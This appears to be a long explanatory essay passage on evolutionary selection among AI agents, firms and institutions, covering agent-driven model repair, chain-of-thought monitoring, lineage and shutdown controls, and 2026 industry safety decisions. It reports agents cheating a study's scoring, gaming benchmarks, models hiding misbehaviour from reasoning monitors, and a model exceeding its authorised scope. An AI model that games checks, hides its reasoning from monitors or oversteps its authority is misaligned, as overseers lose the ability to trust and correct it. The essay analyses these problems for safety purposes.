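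Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, so it was no longer an independent check on that method. They therefore also used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They had not used Petri to select anything, and the chosen methods still outperformed the untrained models in almost every comparison.

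They gave up this safeguard in a more ambitious experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over 60 hours to repair an early, partly trained version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is based on Petri scores, which the agent was optimising for, so it is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmarks. The researchers did block one way of gaming the score by rejecting solutions that made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

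The study also had to suppress cheating by its own agents. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, and most of the others involved trying to get forbidden data or methods past the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reports. The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots. The 2.4% also excludes any cheating the monitor missed. If it caught half, the true number would be 78.

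The study shows agents doing something a body cannot. In about two days, they found a repair for a known fault that a breeder might have needed generations to select for. But agents need a benchmark to work towards, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have none, because they are new, very rare or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to have measured. They also did not test whether the repairs would last if developers later trained the models extensively on other tasks. Shao and colleagues observed losses of refusal, which is a reason to want that test.

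After reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. It also found that biased reasoning, one of the problems it investigated, had declined across successive models, which it tentatively credits to changes in training. Both the new tests and the decline fit Boudry's picture of a breeder correcting mistakes, but Anthropic added the tests only after the incidents.

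### Keeping the detector out of training

Many models write out their reasoning, called a **chain of thought**, before they answer. Companies monitor it because plans to misbehave often appear there. For this reason, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in the August study, but it warns that the same may not be true of future models.

A model that is penalised whenever its chain of thought reveals a bad plan can avoid the penalty either by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. Developers would usually apply such a penalty through **reinforcement learning**, in which a model tries many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earns the most reward more common.

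Suppose, with invented figures, that a forbidden shortcut earns an agent 1 point and brings a 3-point penalty if a monitor sees it. If the monitor sees it 90% of the time, the average penalty is 2.7 points, so training makes the shortcut rarer. But an unseen shortcut earns the point without a penalty, so training also favours whatever kept it hidden. Once the monitor sees the shortcut less than a third of the time, the average penalty is below 1 point and training makes the shortcut more common, though it appears to be getting rarer because the monitor reports it less and less.

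If the monitor does not affect the reward, training does not favour hiding from it. The shortcut may still become more common because it is still rewarded, but the developer can use the monitor to notice this and then correct the task or scoring that rewarded it. In experiments, some models trained against a monitor of their reasoning kept misbehaving, but their reasoning stopped revealing it.

A developer who acts on the monitor's findings is still selecting, but much more weakly than if the findings were used in training. Using a monitor's report to choose one of eight candidate models passes on at most three bits of information about that monitor, while grading a million attempts during training could pass on a million bits. Chen and colleagues similarly stopped counting their hidden benchmark as an independent check after using it once.

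OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has not always managed to. It found that some of its graders, which are language models that score other models' work, had accidentally had access to the reasoning of several models in training, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would eventually degrade monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written from outside the company, mostly agreed with the analysis. The accident shows that the training software also has to enforce a policy of keeping graders from seeing the reasoning.

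Some evidence suggests that hiding is still difficult. OpenAI reports that its reasoning models have difficulty controlling what appears in their chains of thought, and considers this good for safety. It has also published tests of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, with results going back to its o1 and o3 models, so that researchers can follow the trend.

A monitor can also lose its evidence even if no one trains a model against it. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into "unmonitorability". He co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how far people can monitor their models, and the European Union's code of practice now asks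 developers to report this to its AI Office. If more capable models need to write down less of their reasoning, the chain of thought will provide less evidence even when a company keeps its graders away from it.

### Controls on copying and descent

Müller and colleagues propose three kinds of control for AI systems that might evolve. They would restrict replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception and loss of control. Rana and Singh turn the first two into specific requirements for powerful agents. Developers would keep **lineage records**, which trace where each version's prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merged weights came from. They would also log risky actions independently of the agent, run it in a confined environment, and test in advance whether it accepts shutdown.

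| Control | What it does while the developer hosts the model | What is left once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Gated replication | Blocks copies that no person has approved | Cloud companies and server owners can still refuse to run a copy |
| Lineage records | Identify every version that shares a fault | Cooperative publishers may keep them, but private copies go unrecorded |
| Signed, revocable versions | Stop all instances of a version at once | Anyone who controls the computer can turn the signature check off |
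| Shutdown tests | Give grounds for blocking a release | The results hold for the tested version, not for later modifications |

Lineage records have the best support from the experiments, since tracking lines of descent was the fix that finally worked for Ofria. A developer could similarly compare an agent's behaviour in use with that of the version it came from, and investigate any sudden gain. If a fault came to light, the developer could use the records to identify other versions that may have inherited it and to find a clean version to restore. But Ofria could measure copying speed directly, while developers have no single measure of deception or willingness to defect. Even if lineage records narrow the search, developers still need a test that can detect the fault.

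Signatures and gates have to be outside the agent's reach. In a small example from Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor approved each method's exact code before it ran, any edit cancelled the approval, and the scoring program would not score unapproved code. This worked because the agents could not alter the scoring program. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* argues that capable agents may learn to modify such controls, so developers also need outside audits and people who answer for failures. That is a reason to add audits, but technical barriers are still useful, especially where the agent has no access to them.

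Shutdown tests are harder to rely on than measurements of biological kill switches. A microbiologist can measure an escape rate of one in 10⁸ because a single flask holds billions of cells. If an agent passes 300 independent shutdown tests without a failure, we can conclude only that it probably fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to cover different situations, because instances with the same weights tend to do the same thing when a situation repeats. Rana and Singh ask for tests under unfamiliar conditions, which would help.

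Checks at release also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring and containment at every stage of training. If agents can do damage during development, gates, logs and confinement have to be in place from the start.

Only one of Müller and colleagues' three proposals, changing which behavior is rewarded, does not depend on catching defectors. In the filter example, the undetectable defector took over only if it left more copies than the cooperators. If customers, insurers and courts made companies bear the cost of their agents' misconduct, a company would gain less from a hidden defector and have more reason to keep looking for it.

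Publishing a model's weights removes most of the advantages that developers have over bodies. The remaining controls belong to others, such as server owners, cloud companies and the sites that host models. Boudry expects defenders to use docile AI systems to hunt down any that go feral. These systems could help keep an escaped population small, much as the rival strain did in the gut, but they would have to be good at finding AIs that had survived earlier searches.

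## Whether selection acts on agents or on firms

OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and the company carried on without that version. Developers replace their models often, but they keep their staff, data, computers and customers when they do. One could therefore argue that companies are what compete and persist, and that models are their replaceable products. Individual agents would matter even less, since a company can start and stop thousands of them in a day.

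If selection acts on firms rather than on agents, a tumour is a poor guide to which traits will spread. Tumours grow because cells inside one body multiply at different rates. Selection among firms would favour whatever helps a firm grow, even if none of its agents gained anything at another's expense.

### How markets select companies

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explained business behaviour by selection among companies. Companies that make a profit survive, even if it is far below the largest possible, and companies that make losses disappear. Alchian argued that companies therefore don't need to choose the most profitable action, as economists usually assumed they did. He also argued that they can't do so when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap.

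In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling later, although none of them had any foresight. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the traffic moves too, even if no traveller changes course. Similarly, someone who knew what buyers and investors reward could predict which kinds of AI company will grow without knowing what their executives intend.

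Real companies plan, and Alchian then added planning to his analysis. Companies copy what successful competitors seem to have in common, and they try new things. He called imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Some innovation comes from imperfect copying, when a company acquires an unusual trait by mistake and does well partly because of it.

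*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) compared a company's routines to genes. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) defines a routine as an organisation's disposition to go through a sequence of actions in response to cues. A company's usual checks before a product launch are an example. The disposition persists when nobody is acting on it, such as over a weekend. Routines spread when a company opens a second plant, when employees change jobs, or when a law makes a whole industry adopt one.

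| | Alchian | Routines as genes | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Companies' actions | Companies' routines | How it trains, tests, prices and releases models |
| What companies retain | Practices they associate with success | Routines, in the habits of people who work together | Those practices, along with weights, data and code |
| What counts as success | Making any profit | Growing, and having other companies copy the routines | Revenue, and for now also investors' money |

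Investors complicate the test for AI developers. A developer that raises enough money can survive years of losses, so its survival depends partly on investors' forecasts of its profits.

This evolutionary approach has influenced management research more than economics, according to the retrospective essay *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*. The essay describes the interactions between individuals, firms and markets as a continuing research problem, so economics has no settled answer to apply to the debate about AI.

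### Whether a company holds together

Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish two roles in selection, which different things can fill. A **replicator** is what gets copied, such as a gene or a routine. An **interactor** is a cohesive whole whose interactions with its environment determine which replicators get copied more. An animal is the interactor for its genes, and Hodgson and Knudsen argue that a firm is the interactor for its routines.

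They set four minimum conditions. Let p(i, j) be the probability that i ends if j does, and let ε be a small number.

1. If the company ends, each of its routines almost certainly ends too: p(routine, company) ≥ 1 − ε.
2. Each routine is part of the company's structure and deals with the outside world through it.
3. The company and anything outside it can survive without each other: p(outsider, company) < ε and p(company, outsider) < ε.
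4. The company's properties determine how many successors its routines can be expected to leave.

Most firms meet these conditions, but a team of workers inside a firm usually doesn't, because it breaks up if the firm goes bankrupt. A team of agents running on a developer's closed model usually doesn't either, because it stops when the developer switches off the servers, however well its members were doing against other teams.

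Weights fit the scheme less well than routines do. Routines depend on people who are used to working together, and Hodgson and Knudsen report that they seldom survive a merger or takeover intact. A buyer could copy a bankrupt developer's weights file intact and run it the next day. If the developer has published the weights, others can use them without buying them. A company's failure is therefore much more likely to eliminate its working habits than its models.

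Companies are also harder to treat as separate units of selection when they depend on each other. A business that runs all its operations on one developer's model might not survive that developer's collapse, so it isn't fully separate from the developer in Hodgson and Knudsen's sense. The case for treating companies as the units is strongest for developers that keep their weights private and weakest for open models, whose lineages run through thousands of companies and private users.

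### The two groups again, as companies

Suppose the two groups in the earlier Price equation example are two companies' agents, and "cooperators" are agents that help their colleagues instead of competing with them for computing time. Company A still grows by a factor of 2.2 and company B by 1.3. But each company chooses its mix of agents and keeps that mix as it grows, so the defectors' share doesn't rise within either company.

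| | Company A | Company B | Cooperators in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Next round, with selection inside the groups | 168 of 220 | 18 of 130 | 53.1% |
| Next round, with none inside | 176 of 220 | 26 of 130 | 57.7% |

The covariance between companies is still 0.135, and the within-group term is now zero. Dividing 0.135 by the mean fitness of 1.75 gives the rise of 7.7 percentage points.

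The difference grows over time. With selection inside the groups, the share of cooperators falls below half by the sixth generation. Without it, the share reaches 76% after five rounds and then approaches 80% as almost all the agents come to belong to company A. It cannot pass 80% because that is the share of cooperators within A, which never changes. The total can rise further only if A changes its policy or a new competitor enters.

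A company comes close to having no selection among its own agents if they all run on the same weights, share no notes, and are kept or replaced as a team. It could easily reintroduce that selection by copying whichever agents customers rate best, which would favor agents like the one that learned to hand out refunds for high ratings.

The example also assumes that A grows faster *because* its agents cooperate. As with Shelton and Michod's herds of fast deer, the covariance would be the same if A grew faster only because it had more chips. Ruling this out would require comparing many companies that are alike in other respects, but there are only a handful of leading developers.

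### Agents that serve the company and harm everyone else

A lion without cancer is healthier than one with it, and more dangerous to zebras. A company that removes the defectors among its AI agents could likewise become better at whatever it does, including things that harm people outside it.

The calculation leaves those people out. Suppose the trait is a readiness to hide a product's faults from buyers, and that it raises a company's growth as much as cooperation did. The trait then also rises from 50% to 57.7% in one round. Agents with this trait work well with others in their company, and a monitor looking for agents that cheat their own company would find nothing wrong. The model that El and Zou trained to win over an audience served its imagined employer in the same way when it misrepresented the products.

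The trait stops spreading only if the harm comes back to the company. In the example, a company in which a share p of the agents have the trait grows by a factor of 1 + 1.5p. Suppose fines, lawsuits and lost customers reduce that to

growth = 1 + (1.5 − f) × p

where f is the cost the company bears when all its agents have the trait. If f is 1, the trait still spreads, though only to 53.6% after one round. If f is 2, company A shrinks to 60 agents and company B to 90, and the trait falls to 44%.

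This works without anyone having to identify the guilty agents. A court can fine a company, which can then retrain its model, whereas fining an agent would be pointless. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a practice carries a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a company worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Penalties after the event therefore deter the largest harms least, unless insurance or rules that apply in advance make up the difference.

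### How strong selection among companies is

Luck matters a lot because there are few leading developers. If three of the top five are cautious and one of the five fails for reasons unrelated to caution, the cautious share goes from 60% to either 50% or 75%. Among 1,000 companies, a single failure would barely change the share.

Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to warn against inferring too much from survival. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's long survival is poor evidence of good judgement until we know how many companies started. A developer that is still leading in ten years may owe little to its safety policy, whether strict or lax.

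If a single developer dominated, there would be no selection among companies. Hendrycks describes such a case in a story he considers far too optimistic. A laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage competitors. The AI is safe only because the laboratory's researchers are trustworthy, and a monopoly with less trustworthy researchers would be just as free of competitive pressure.

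Selection also takes time. If cautious and incautious companies begin with equal shares of the market and one kind grows 10% faster each year, it will take about 23 years to reach a 90% share. If one kind grows by a factor of 2.2 each year and the other by 1.3, it takes just over four. Young AI companies may well differ that much for a year or two, but the technology, the laws and the companies' own policies are likely to change before either kind reaches that share.

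Imitation changes companies faster than selection does. Suppose company B sees A growing and closes half the gap between them, so that half of B's agents cooperate in the next round. Cooperators then make up 241 of the 350 agents, or 69%. Selection accounts for about 8 points of the rise and imitation for about 11. Imitation also reduces the differences that selection acts on. If B copied A's mix completely, both companies would be at 80%, and selection between them could no longer change the share of cooperators.

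Alchian pointed out that companies imitate whatever successful companies seem to share, so they can copy the wrong thing. If a developer has more computing power than its competitors and also tests its models less, the competitors may copy the lighter testing because they can't afford the computers. A trait that never helped anyone can spread this way. Employees also take routines with them when they move between companies.

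Managers also choose routines by judging how well they will work, without waiting for the market to test them. Hodgson and Knudsen call this "vicarious selection", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Such foresight makes the process less Darwinian on Boudry and Friederich's scale, but it doesn't always weaken the effects of competition. If managers expect to lose customers by being cautious, they may give up caution before any cautious company has lost a customer, so competition can change companies' behaviour without any selection taking place.

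### What aviation and nuclear power show

Even strong selection among companies might favour safety. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where flying has become much safer over decades of competition between airlines. Passengers care a great deal about safety, so airlines publicise their safety records and investigate every accident. Safety failures can also ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

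Their other example is nuclear power. Some early critics expected competition to build cheap reactors quickly to weaken safety standards. Instead, nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy produced, including deaths from major accidents. The estimated frequency of reactor core damage has also fallen over the decades. Some analysts now think the safety rules are excessive.

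Boudry and Friederich claim that competition need not make technologies dangerous, provided that customers want safety, regulation is strict and companies are liable for harm. They don't conclude that competition alone makes technologies safe. In the example above, those three conditions make f large.

The two industries became safe for different reasons. Airline customers are on board when a plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to avoid careless companies. Most people who buy electricity live nowhere near the reactor and can't tell how well it is run. Customers' choices therefore explain much less of the nuclear industry's safety, and regulation presumably explains more. With AI products, customers probably punish some kinds of bad behavior but not others. A company will quickly drop an assistant that deletes its files, but it may be content with one that deceives other people on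 its behalf.

Boudry and Friederich name two differences that could make AI harder to regulate:

- **Range of application.** Engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as a loss of coolant, and trace how each could happen. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can concentrate on a few critical steps, such as enriching uranium. AI could do harm in many unrelated ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to concentrating political power, and regulators may not think of them all in advance.
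- **Opacity.** Engineers understand how reactors and aircraft work. They often can't explain why a neural network behaves as it does, or predict what a new one will be able to do.

They nevertheless doubt that a wide range of uses would favour selfish AI. They argue that because people will use AI for so many things, many different testers, customers and regulators will select it, all with some foresight. This is a fair answer to the idea that selection would be blind, but each of these selectors checks for what concerns it, so a trait that none of them checks for will get past them all.

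Aviation's safety record also depended on learning from accidents. Investigators could study a crash while thousands of other planes kept flying, and their findings improved the next design. AI companies can learn in the same way from failures that stay small. The comparison with aviation is most useful for those failures, and is of little use for a failure too large to recover from.

### What developers did in 2026

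Developers' recent decisions point in both directions. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

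That is close to what Hendrycks predicted, because the new condition refers directly to competitors. It is also a clear case of foresight producing the change that selection would have produced. Anthropic changed its policy in case a pause would let others get ahead, not after losing out to a less careful company and copying it.

By contrast, OpenAI decided in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI thus gave up a launch, at least for a time, while its competitors continued. Two days after the report, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, though Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) says that Google restricted access at first.

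Both decisions are changes within a company that carries on, so in the Price equation they belong in the term for changes between one round and the next, not in the selection term. The selection term is the covariance between caution and growth, which remains unknown. To estimate it, we would need to know whether OpenAI loses customers by holding the model back, or gains them because businesses prefer a supplier that does. A week or two of evidence can't settle that. OpenAI may also have had a simpler motive, since a model that exceeds its authority is a bad product for both the company and its customers. A model that obeys its owner perfectly but harms other people would be a harder test of a company's caution.

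Developers have also begun to copy one another's precautions. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that six companies signed with the White House on 29 September.

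Agreements like these could remove the advantage of being less careful, which is how Hendrycks thinks people might stop the process. But the White House agreement is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that signed it and quietly cut its safety spending would be defecting from a cooperative group, and the agreement includes no penalty that would make this unprofitable.

### Institutions as the unit

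Companies operate inside larger institutions, such as markets, legal systems and states, which differ in how long they last and how widely others copy them. A country with lax rules might attract AI companies from a stricter one, which might then relax its own rules. The same penalty could stop a harmful trait in one country and have no effect in another.

This makes institutions units of selection if the term requires only that some persist and grow while others don't. Boudry and Friederich, following Godfrey-Smith, count empires and human societies as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they grow at different rates but have no clear acts of reproduction.

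In his 2023 paper, Rainey applies a stricter standard. A honeybee colony produces daughter colonies that resemble it because they descend from a single queen, but human societies produce nothing comparable. One society may expand and displace another, but he likens this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of the United Kingdom, a mainly ecological process. Political and religious ideas also pass freely between societies, so selection can act on those ideas without any society having offspring.

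Rainey argues that to turn human groups into units like hives, someone would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to move or have children outside their group, and split each successful group in two to replace one that had failed. Even then, the arrangement would collapse without constant enforcement, because individuals would gain by breaking the rules. He considers such a transition practically impossible and would find it horrific.

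Selection among whole institutions is therefore likely to be slow and weak, and most institutional change will come from copying and deliberate reform. Institutions still matter because they set the fines, liabilities and standards that determine which companies do well, much as Ray's rules for allocating processor time determined whether long or short programs spread in Tierra.

### People and AI as one unit

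Rainey thinks a different combination is much more likely to become a unit, namely people together with the AI systems they use. Rainey and Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing dependence between the two could lead selection to act on them jointly. Dependence alone is not enough, however. By Rainey's account, a combination of human and AI would become an evolutionary individual only if

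- combinations differ from one another;
- the way the two partners interact affects how successful they are;
- combinations give rise to new combinations; and
- the new ones inherit the interaction, so that they resemble their parents.

At first, something outside the partners can impose these conditions. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria. The researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, so each well looked yellow. Every two days, they kept 30 of the wells and used each to start two new ones.

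Green cells grew slightly faster. When the researchers picked the 30 wells at random, green took over all of them within 35 rounds. When they picked the wells closest to an even mixture, the communities stayed yellow. The bacteria could not reproduce as a community, but the researchers' procedure did that for them, and it was enough to hold back the faster-growing strain.

For families, the scaffold would be a rule that children receive copies of their parents' AI systems, as Rainey imagines. But human generations last 25 years or more, so ten rounds of selection would take at least 250 years. AI systems change so quickly that little of what the first generation passed on would probably still be in use by then.

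*Autogenic transitions in individuality* notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. Hodgson and Knudsen don't require businesses to reproduce, only that their routines be copied. They describe this copying as difficult because so much of a routine is unwritten knowledge shared by people who work together. Rainey suggests that AI could remove this difficulty. If a company's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions were held in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it, creating a descendant of the original company.

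Competition would then favour the companies that most reliably produced others like themselves. Rainey expects people in such companies to be hired, trained or kept on according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. He thinks their position could resemble that of mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Mitochondria were once free-living bacteria, but after joining with another microbe they lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Although humans made AI, Rainey sees nothing in evolutionary theory that guarantees humans the controlling role.

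He acknowledges that this is speculative. Companies that use AI may well be growing more alike, but often because they rent the same model from the same developer. Inheritance would require a new company to resemble the company it came from more closely than it resembles the developer's other customers. A chain that opened each new branch with a copy of an existing branch's AI system, including everything the system had learned there, would come much closer to inheritance. Selection could act on these branches if the chain then copied the most successful ones.
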